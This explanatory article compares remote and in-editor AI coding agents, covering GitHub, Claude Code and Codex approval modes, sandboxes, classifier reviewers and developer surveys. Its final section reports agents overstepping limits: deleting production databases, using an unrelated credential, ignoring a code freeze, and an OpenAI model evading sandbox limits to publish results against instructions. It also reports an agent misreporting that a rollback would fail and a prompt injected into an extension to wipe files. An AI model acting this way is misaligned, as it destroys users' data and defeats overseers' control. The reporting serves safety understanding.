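# Remote coding agents and in-editor assistants: how supervision, code review, permissions and reliability differ

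## What are the two arrangements, and how does a task pass through each?

An AI coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads a codebase, edits it, runs commands and tries again until the task appears complete. Developers use them in two main arrangements. An in-editor assistant works in the developer's editor and files while the developer is present. A remote agent, which vendors also call a cloud, background or asynchronous agent, runs on another machine without live supervision and returns a finished change. The same model, and even the same product, can work in both arrangements. They differ in when a person first sees the work and how much effort it takes to correct at that point.

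### Editors, repositories and agents

Most developers write code in an editor, or integrated development environment (IDE), such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code), which highlights syntax, flags errors and helps with debugging. A project's code is stored in a repository, and version-control software, usually Git, records the repository's history as a series of commits. Each commit is a reversible set of changes with a short description. To avoid disturbing colleagues' work, a developer commits to a branch, which is a separate copy of the code's history. Teams often track bugs and requests as "issues" on a platform such as GitHub.

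When the branch is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the branch's changes to the project. Colleagues review it, ask for changes and then merge or close it. A pull request can begin as a draft, which marks it as not yet ready for review. On many projects, a server also builds the software and runs its tests for each pull request, a practice called continuous integration (CI). GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions, where automated jobs are called "workflows".

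*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model's reply may contain a tool call, such as opening a file, replacing lines or running the tests. The harness may show the developer an approval prompt before it runs the tool. It then adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, and the loop ends when a reply marks the task as complete. If a test fails, the model receives the result as text, and its next reply can contain a different edit. Autocomplete has no such loop. It suggests a few lines at the cursor, which the developer accepts or ignores.

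### A date bug in the editor

Suppose an invoicing program reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March when the customer meant 3 April. The developer opens the repository in an editor and tells the agent in its panel that imported invoices swap day and month. The agent finds the function that parses dates, edits it and proposes to run the tests. Each step appears on the screen as it happens, and depending on the settings, the agent waits for approval before editing a file or running a command.

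Suppose the first edit makes the program read every date with the day first. The developer remembers that American customers use the same import, interrupts the agent and tells it that the format should follow the customer's country. The second edit does this, and the tests pass. The developer then reads the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and may rewrite a line by hand.

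The shared repository is still unchanged at this point. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists the steps left to the developer after an in-editor change: creating the branch, writing the commit message, pushing the commits, opening and describing the pull request, and getting a review. Many agents can do some of these steps on request. The commit normally carries the developer's name, CI runs, and a colleague reviews the change if the project's rules require it.

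A person could therefore see or stop the work when writing the prompt, at each approval prompt, at any moment of the run, when reading the diff, and during CI and review. But every check before the pull request depends on one person, the one who wanted the change.

### The same bug on a remote machine

GitHub's remote agent is a convenient example because the company documents each step. It launched as "Copilot coding agent" and is now called "Copilot cloud agent". The developer writes an issue describing the swapped dates and assigns it to Copilot. According to GitHub's instructions, the agent receives the issue's title, description and any comments made before assignment. It does not receive later comments on the issue, so anyone with more to add has to post it on the pull request. It is therefore easier to mention the American customers before assigning the issue.

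According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent adds an eyes emoji to the issue, creates a branch whose name begins with "copilot/", opens a draft pull request and then starts a session inside GitHub Actions. As GitHub described it at launch, a virtual machine boots, copies the repository, sets up the environment and searches the code. The agent then edits the code, runs tests and pushes commits to the draft. Colleagues can follow its steps in a session log, but they don't have to. A session ends after at most 59 minutes, even if the task is unfinished.

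Before it hands over the change, the agent by default scans its code for security flaws, leaked passwords and dangerous dependencies, and obtains comments from a review agent. It then requests the developer's review. From here on the human gates are firm. On GitHub's account of the agent's safeguards:

- the agent cannot mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it;
- the person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it, so a project that requires approvals needs a second person;
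- the project's CI workflows wait until someone with write access has looked at the code and clicked a button, unless the project has switched this off.

If the remote agent makes the same mistaken first edit, so that the code reads every date day-first, nobody interrupts it. The tests may well pass, since the old tests did not cover the bug. In the editor, one sentence was enough to correct the mistake, but here the reviewer has to notice from the finished diff that American invoices will now break, write a comment, and look again after the agent pushes a new commit.

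Starting the cloud agent with a prompt instead of an issue falls between the two arrangements. The developer gets a branch first, and can read the diff and send further prompts before any pull request exists.

### Location, supervision and authorship

Where an agent works, whether anyone watches it, and whose name the change carries can vary independently, though people often conflate them. In the worked example, the three change together.

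An agent can run remotely under close supervision. According to GitHub's launch post, the agent mode in VS Code may use the developer's own computer or a remote development container. With a remote container, the commands run in a data centre, but the developer still follows each edit. An agent can also run locally and unattended. Robbes and colleagues describe users who set the harness to accept every tool call automatically, and GitHub's *Using automations* distinguishes cloud automations from local ones, which start scheduled tasks on the developer's own machine. A terminal agent, which a developer starts from the command line, may run with or without supervision, depending on whether the developer stays at the desk.

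The names on commits and pull requests are a poor guide to either arrangement. Copilot's cloud agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who gave the task as co-author, and since March 2026 each commit message has linked to the session log, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains. Agents on a developer's machine more often add themselves as co-authors beneath the developer's name, and a setting can remove that line. Defaults also change. Penligent's *VS Code Copilot Co-Author*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes a change of 16 April 2026 that switched on Copilot's co-author line for all AI-generated code in VS Code, including single completions. For scheduled runs, GitHub attributes the pull request to whoever created the automation, perhaps months earlier, though that person may not have been watching when the agent wrote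 the code.

Robbes and colleagues point out that completions in an editor leave no explicit trace in a repository, whereas agents leave many. Researchers who study public pull requests can therefore observe remote agents much more easily than they can observe a developer correcting an assistant in an editor.

A product's name is a poor guide to which arrangement is in use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) sort the tools into autocomplete, "sync" agents that work alongside the developer and "async" agents that work alone, but acknowledge that the boundary between the last two is blurring. They note that Codex and Claude Code can handle small subtasks interactively or take a larger task and return a pull request. In their view, the practical distinction depends more on the task and the degree of supervision than on the technology.

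### From autocomplete to scheduled agents

Demirer and colleagues begin their history in June 2022, when GitHub launched Copilot as an autocomplete tool. Editors added chat windows in September 2023. From early 2025, several products let an agent work directly in the editor, changing many files and running tests while the developer watched.

Remote agents arrived within weeks of that spring's local ones. OpenAI released Codex CLI, a terminal agent, on 16 April 2025 and a cloud agent called Codex on 16 May, according to update notices reproduced in Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI as an Agent* (2025). (An older family of OpenAI models used the same name until March 2023.) GitHub introduced its remote agent on 19 May.

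In 2026 the vendors began to let tasks start automatically. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2 June 2026) announced that the agent could run hourly, daily or weekly, or whenever somebody opened an issue or updated a pull request. One of its examples is a nightly run that looks for failing tests, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. By August, a comment containing a chosen phrase could also start a run (GitHub, *Trigger Copilot automations with comments*, 2026). Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Code, Routines, runs on Anthropic's cloud on a schedule or in response to a repository event. At launch, daily limits ranged from five runs on the Pro plan to twenty-five on Team and Enterprise accounts, according to aicentral's *Building Around the Builders*.

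Late in the year, the editor was becoming a place to manage agents that nobody watches continuously. On 28 October, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of Projects, in which Copilot runs several agents in the background and returns pull requests for review. In its release notes of 16 November, GitHub (2026) announced an experimental VS Code inbox that puts the agent sessions needing attention first, and a way to continue a cloud session on a phone. Other companies' editors are changing in similar ways. Thomas, in *GitHub Copilot arrive dans JetBrains Air*, reports that since 3 November Copilot can run there either locally or in a container on a new virtual machine.

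The table lists products that work both as remote agents and as in-editor assistants. The Copilot entries describe late 2026, while the others rely on accounts that are from earlier in the year or have no exact date. One of those accounts, *What Are Coding Agents?*, is OpenHands' guide to its own product.

| Product | On the developer's machine | On a remote machine | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
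| GitHub Copilot | Autocomplete and agents in the editor; local automations | Cloud agent; cloud automations | GitHub |
| OpenAI Codex | Terminal agent | Cloud agent, one sandbox per task | OpenHands |
| Claude Code | Terminal agent | Cloud sessions through Routines | aicentral |
| Cursor | Agent in the editor | Agents that a developer can start from GitHub | Demirer and colleagues |
| OpenHands | Command-line tool and a visual workspace | OpenHands Cloud, with triggers from GitHub, Slack and others | OpenHands |

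Agents of all kinds have spread quickly. Robbes and colleagues estimated that by February 2026, between 22% and 29% of the 128,018 GitHub projects in their sample had adopted one. More than 40% of pull requests began as an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual report, as cited in The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*. This figure does not measure the share of remote work, because an agent on a laptop can also open a draft.

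### What each side argues

The argument for remote agents starts from developers' limited time. *The Cloud Agent Thesis*, by nader, who works at Cognition, is one of the fuller statements of it. Cognition sells the remote agent Devin, and the essay defends charging for such agents by usage, so the company gains when customers run more sessions. The essay compares using a local agent to pair programming and using a remote one to delegation. A developer can describe ten tasks, start a session for each and come back to ten pull requests. Much of a team's backlog, such as dependency upgrades, missing tests and bugs with clear reproduction steps, needs no steering and waits only because nobody has time. Colleagues who do not program can also request a small fix from a chat channel.

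Isolation is another argument for remote agents. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes a separate cloud sandbox for every task, so parallel tasks do not change the same copy of the files, and any damage from a bad command happens away from the developer's machine. According to OpenAI (2025), these sandboxes also had no internet access at launch. GitHub argues that remote agents also leave a better record, because their steps stay in commits and logs that the whole team can read, while decisions made in a live editor session are lost unless someone commits them. GitHub sells both arrangements, but its cloud agent also uses Actions minutes and AI credits, which customers pay for once they exceed their allowance.

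Those who prefer to work in the editor reply that the developer's presence is a safeguard. According to aicentral, a developer's judgement during an interactive run is a continuous check on what the agent reads and produces, and scheduled or triggered runs remove that check. Some evidence supports correcting the agent early. Robbes and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and colleagues of 19 developers using Cursor, in which those who handed over the whole task succeeded less often than those who split it up. The main barrier was that the agent lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, and supplying it helped. All 19 worked in an editor, so the study supports working in steps but doesn't show how a remote agent would have performed.

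A developer who followed the date fix knows why the parser now checks the customer's country, but a reviewer who sees only the finished diff has to work out the reason. GitHub's session log helps only if the reviewer opens it.

The Cognition essay concedes that live steering is the right mode for architectural decisions, complex debugging and ambiguous requirements, and that with ten parallel sessions the constraint becomes review capacity rather than engineers' hours. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much of a team's work someone can specify in advance and check quickly afterwards. The date bug would suit a remote agent well if the issue named the rule for each country and attached two sample invoices. If the issue read only "dates are wrong", the agent would have to pick a rule, and nobody would see which one it had picked until the pull request arrived.

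## What may each kind of agent do without asking?

Besides editing a file, an agent fixing the swapped dates runs the tests, may install a date library and eventually pushes a commit. Any of these other actions can delete files, send data elsewhere or change a shared system, and the diff may not show it. Vendors control such actions with an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop for permission, and a sandbox, which determines what a command can reach once it runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats the two as separate layers.

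In-editor and terminal agents have relied mainly on approval prompts, which need somebody to answer them, and remote agents on sandboxes, which work unattended. The difference narrowed in 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced a second model that can approve actions in the developer's place.

The table compares five configurations, as their makers described them in 2026.

| Configuration | Editing project files | Running commands | Reaching the network |
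|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks | Asks, except for harmless commands | Asks |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Goes ahead | A second model decides | A second model decides |
| Codex on the developer's machine | Goes ahead | Goes ahead inside the project folder | Asks |
| Codex cloud | Goes ahead | Goes ahead inside a container | Off during the task, unless the team enables it |
| Copilot cloud agent | Goes ahead | Goes ahead inside a temporary machine | A firewall blocks unauthorised hosts |

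### Prompts and rules on the developer's machine

Claude Code began with the strictest of these settings. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a default that lets the agent read files and run a few safe commands but requires explicit approval for nearly everything else. Anthropic now calls this Manual mode. On the date bug, the agent would read the parser without asking, then wait for approval before editing it and again before running the tests. Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, also asks before it modifies a file or executes a command.

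Developers can settle some of these decisions in advance with allow, ask and deny rules. An allow rule for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, removes one recurring prompt. A deny rule blocks a command in every mode. Broad allow rules are risky. One that covers every command beginning with `python` permits almost anything, because a short Python script can delete or upload files.

A permission mode changes the baseline for a whole session. Besides Manual and auto mode, Claude Code has four:

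- accept-edits mode lets the agent change, move and delete files in the working folder, and the developer reads the diff afterwards;
- plan mode lets the agent explore the code but normally holds back edits until the developer approves a written plan;
- "don't ask" mode refuses anything that would otherwise produce a prompt, which suits automated jobs with nobody present;
- bypass mode skips nearly all prompts and safety checks.

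### Approval by habit

Users approve most permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the system's design at launch, reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users are inattentive, since most commands are routine and deserve approval. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to object to.

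Anthropic also tested how much attention people pay to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at stake, so they may have been less careful than at work. The decline over a session is more informative than the overall rate because the stakes were equally low throughout. Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make the automatic check the default.

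Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among OpenAI staff. A sizable minority of Codex users there allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

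### Sandboxes on the developer's machine

A local sandbox makes many commands safe to run without asking, so the developer has fewer decisions to make. Claude Code's sandbox, released in October 2025, uses operating system features to enforce two limits. Commands can change files only in the working folder, and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. If a command needs a new site, the developer gets a prompt.

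Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. A hijacked agent could send the developer's login keys elsewhere if there were no network limit, or escape the sandbox and then gain network access if there were no file limit. Both limits also cover any script or program that a command starts, which a list of approved command names cannot guarantee. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, though the company gives no sample size.

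Codex runs in a sandbox by default. In a folder under version control, the recommended setting lets the agent read and edit files and run commands, but requires it to ask before writing elsewhere or using the network. The folder's `.git` directory, which holds the repository's history, is read-only. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran in the sandbox without a prompt and 720 needed a decision.

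For its own staff, OpenAI makes the sandbox compulsory, blocks some sites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation.

### When a model gives the approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a different remedy on 24 March. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate model that labels each action as safe or unsafe, takes over most approvals. An action passes through these steps:

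1. The developer's own allow, ask and deny rules apply. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as blanket permission for Python.
2. The agent may read files and edit those in the working folder without review, apart from certain protected files.
3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer.

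The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command, and the contents because they may contain a prompt injection.

Vague requests do not count as permission. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on the laptop.

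At launch, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated an earlier remark as consent. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every prompt carefully. In August it claimed only that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

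Some evidence for that claim comes from real use. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the comparison was observational, and people may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would explain some of the gap.

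On 14 August, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November it was the built-in default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. At launch, auto mode blocked pushes directly to the main branch and allowed them to the session's working branch. It now allows pushes to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including the main one. A local agent can therefore put a commit on the shared main branch with no prompt, unless the repository's protection rules stop it or the developer adds a rule that requires a prompt. The classifier still blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, or disabling CI checks.

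The defaults differ when nobody is there to approve actions. If a script launches Claude Code without choosing a mode, recent versions start in Manual mode and refuse any action that needs approval, unless a rule or another program approves it.

OpenAI's equivalent, *Auto-review*, keeps the sandbox as the main protection. A reviewer agent judges only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and the file and network limits stay the same. Developers have to switch on Auto-review; otherwise, these requests go to them. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped for the user three times. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for a human roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval.

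The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. Testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and it never examines what happens inside the sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode can also run without a sandbox, in which case a command that the classifier wrongly approves can reach anything the developer's account can.

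### Limits on a remote machine

A remote agent works away from the developer's personal files and logins, so its maker can let most commands run and restrict what goes in and out of the machine. GitHub creates a new environment for each session of Copilot cloud agent and destroys it afterwards. A firewall, on by default, blocks connections to unauthorised hosts. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that the agent can access only the repository where it is working. The agent also ignores comments from people without write permission, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

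GitHub does not let the agent run `git push` or other Git commands directly. It allows only a simple push to one branch, usually a new one made for the task. But if someone mentions @copilot on an existing pull request, the agent can write to that pull request's branch, which may hold a colleague's work.

Claude Code on the web, Anthropic's remote version, enforces a similar restriction through a proxy. The real GitHub credential stays outside the sandbox, so malicious code that took over the sandbox could not steal it from there. The agent logs in to the proxy with a separate, limited credential. When the agent pushes code, the proxy checks that the push is going to the configured branch, attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

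Codex cloud splits each run into two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install packages the team has specified and can read configured secrets, such as passwords for a private package server. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent phase runs offline unless the team has enabled internet access.

As the worked example showed, people control the merge on GitHub, and CI doesn't run until someone with write access approves it. This approval is meant to protect credentials more than code quality. CI workflows may hold secret tokens, and a pull request can change the workflow files, so GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. It advises reviewers to be especially alert to changes in `.github/workflows/` before they let CI run.

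The drawback is that neither the agent nor its reviewer learns whether the tests pass on the server until someone approves the run. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets CI run immediately (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Waiting for approval is still the default, according to GitHub's documentation.

Two changes in April gave organisations more control over where the agent works. Before then, each repository had its own file specifying the agent's machine. GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that administrators could set one machine type for the whole organisation and lock the choice. This affects security as well as speed, because a machine that the organisation hosts itself can give the agent access to internal systems. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that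 the agent would cryptographically sign every commit, which shows that the agent made it and that nobody has altered it since. The agent could then work in repositories that require signed commits, where it had previously been blocked.

Microsoft describes runs in which the agent only prepares its changes and the user decides whether to open a pull request.

### Limits chosen in advance

Suppose the date fix needs a library the project does not yet use. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks to install it, and the developer checks the name and agrees. In Codex cloud, the agent cannot download it once the offline phase has begun, so someone must already have listed it in the setup or enabled internet access for that environment. If the team enables access to avoid such failures, later tasks in the same environment also get it, even if they don't need it. Giving tasks more access than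 they need has contributed to the incidents in the next section.

A permission prompt lets the developer judge a request in context. Adding a library may be reasonable for one task but strange during a spelling correction. However, the developer may be less careful by the fiftieth prompt of the day. A sandbox applies the same limits to every command, but whoever configured it may have set the wrong ones.

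No permission system described here would catch the mistaken first edit from the worked example, which makes the code read every date with the day first. The edit stays in the project folder and touches no secrets, and auto mode allows such edits because the developer can review them through version control. A developer who accepts this default reviews the finished diff rather than each edit, much as they would with a remote agent. The remaining difference is that Copilot's cloud agent cannot merge its branch, while a local agent in auto mode may already have pushed to the main branch by the end of the task.

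### What developers ask for

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and the paid survey platform Prolific, and discarded about two-thirds of 583 submissions as incomplete, careless or suspect. Nearly 64% of those who gave a country lived in the United States. The sample is not representative, and the researchers do not report separate results for local and remote agents.

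Most respondents (57%) said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary. Respondents' reasons for stepping in mostly concerned the task itself: 65% cited an agent that had misread the task or gone off course, 54% a mistaken or needlessly complicated approach, and 51% edits beyond what they had requested. Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command, which is the problem permission systems mainly address.

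Most respondents wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). A prompt before every shell command doesn't neatly match either request.

The survey supports Anthropic's account of habitual approval. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, from reading secret files to using the internet, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be chance. It was 70% among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, and 43% among those who did not. These are self-reports, and quickly approving a familiar, low-risk command can be sensible. The researchers also didn't ask about allow lists.

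How much autonomy an agent gets depends more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to individual habit.

Of the 175 respondents who gave a usable answer about what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, 66% mentioned reliability and 59% asked for agents that show what they do, work within limits or allow mistakes to be undone. A remote sandbox with its own branch partly meets the second request, because it limits access and makes code changes easy to discard. Seeing what the agent did still takes effort, and only 20% of all respondents logged or audited agent actions.

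*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a smaller survey of 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected occurred.

Shukla and colleagues then built Hedwig, a terminal agent that learns when to stop for the developer. Some rules always apply, such as never writing to the folder with production settings. For other actions, a small statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity and whether the developer approved or refused similar actions before. In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig proceeds silently with actions that score above 0.90. It also proceeds with those between 0.20 and 0.90 but lists them for later inspection, and it stops for the developer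 on anything lower. If the developer refuses several changes to one file, Hedwig becomes more likely to stop before changing that file again.

The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks with 11 write operations. They gave Hedwig an invented history of a cautious developer's decisions and gave Claude Code written instructions with the same preferences. A third model, used as a judge, classified four of the operations as needing a check-in. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others, while Claude Code stopped for two of the four. With a permissive developer's preferences, the judge classified no operations as needing a check-in, but Hedwig still stopped four times, while Claude Code didn't stop at all. These counts exclude Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts.

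Each condition ran only once, and no developers have yet tried Hedwig in a formal study. Although Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, someone who approves them out of habit could still train it to stop less often.

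## What has gone wrong when agents had too much access?

In four of the six incidents described here, an agent deleted part of a production system, the live servers and data that customers use. Programmers normally test changes on a separate development or staging copy. A bad code edit is usually easy to undo from the repository's history, but a deleted database can be restored only if a backup survived the deletion. The other two incidents involved a tampered editor extension and an internal OpenAI model that published its results against instructions.

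### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the agent of Replit, an online development platform. The agent worked on Replit's platform, but Lemkin steered it in conversation, so this was more like using an in-editor assistant than a remote agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

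The test and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent could write to it directly. He had ordered a "code freeze" and repeated the order in capital letters eleven times, but nothing on the platform enforced it, and the agent kept its access. Lemkin was apparently away at the time, since a Fast Company report, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, describes him ordering the freeze and later returning to find the records gone.

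The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot modify the original. If the agent removes a column from the development database, the next time the user publishes the app, that column is also removed from the production database, but Replit first warns of possible data loss and asks for approval.

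### Deletions with a developer's credentials

A developer who follows an agent's work closely can still miss a mistake. In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) when it destroyed the live system behind his online courses, a case that Fortune (2026) covered. He was using Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform records what it has already built in a state file.

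In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (alexeyondata) explains that he had left the Terraform state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. The agent unpacked it, replacing the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. The agent then said it would delete everything through Terraform because this was simpler than removing items individually. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it proceed.

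He discovered the mistake at about 11 p.m., when he found the course platform offline. Two and a half years of students' work was gone, along with the automatic backups. AWS support found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev caught the first error because the list on his screen looked wrong. He missed the second because he had not noticed the agent replacing the state file, so the command seemed correct. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He had also rejected its advice to keep the new site's infrastructure separate, which would have cost perhaps $5 to $10 a month more. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and an automated job restores one each night to check that it works.

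Two months later, an agent in the Cursor editor deleted the production database of Jer Crane's company PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when a credential failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume.

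Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. He had to restore a three-month-old backup and help his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the host's side. The company keeps separate offsite backups in case of disaster. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

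Crane says that every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab lists narrower types but concedes that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required. Either way, the agent could read a file that contained a powerful credential.

Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation of what went wrong. A model asked about its earlier actions generates new text, which may not identify their cause. Railway confirms the token, the request and the deletion, so the basic facts do not depend on that explanation. Crane does not mention whether he was watching the session. The deletion took nine seconds, so watching would probably have helped only if the agent had needed permission to delete.

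Grigorev and Crane both lost the backups they could see, and recovered their data because the hosting company had another copy.

### Amazon's objection

A similar incident occurred at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in mid-December 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon denies that AI caused the incident.

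Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It calls the event extremely limited. The interruption affected only the service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

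Kiro could delete the environment because it had excessive permissions, but that does not explain why it chose to. An engineer with the same role might have picked a less drastic fix or made the same mistake. Amazon's remedy helps in both cases because a second person now has to agree. The public accounts do not make clear how closely the engineers were watching.

### The tampered Amazon Q extension

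An in-editor assistant can also become dangerous through an update. Developers install the Amazon Q assistant as a VS Code extension. In July 2025, an outsider obtained a GitHub token from the system that built the extension and used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. The token had more access than it should have, and the code went out automatically in version 1.84.0, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025).

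The code added to the Amazon Q Developer extension contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that the change entered the repository on 13 July and was released on 17 July, and that AWS discovered the problem on 23 July after security researchers flagged it. For the six days between release and discovery, developers could install what looked like a routine update. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) also dates the change to 13 July, based on public commit logs.

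No check at AWS stopped the release of the malicious code, but the attacker's syntax error prevented it from running. AWS revoked the credentials, withdrew the release and issued a clean version. AWS said that no customers lost data, McLaughlin reported in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*. AWS's bulletin at first mentioned only an attempted change to the code. In the 25 July update, AWS acknowledged that the malicious code had shipped. An approval prompt would have protected developers only if it had appeared before each deletion.

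### An OpenAI model that published its results

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure by an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and was available to a limited group of staff. In one test, the model tried to improve on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got around the sandbox's limits on outside access and opened a public pull request.

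OpenAI closed the pull request quickly but does not say how long it took to notice it. Closing the pull request kept its code out of the project, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record submissions cited it.

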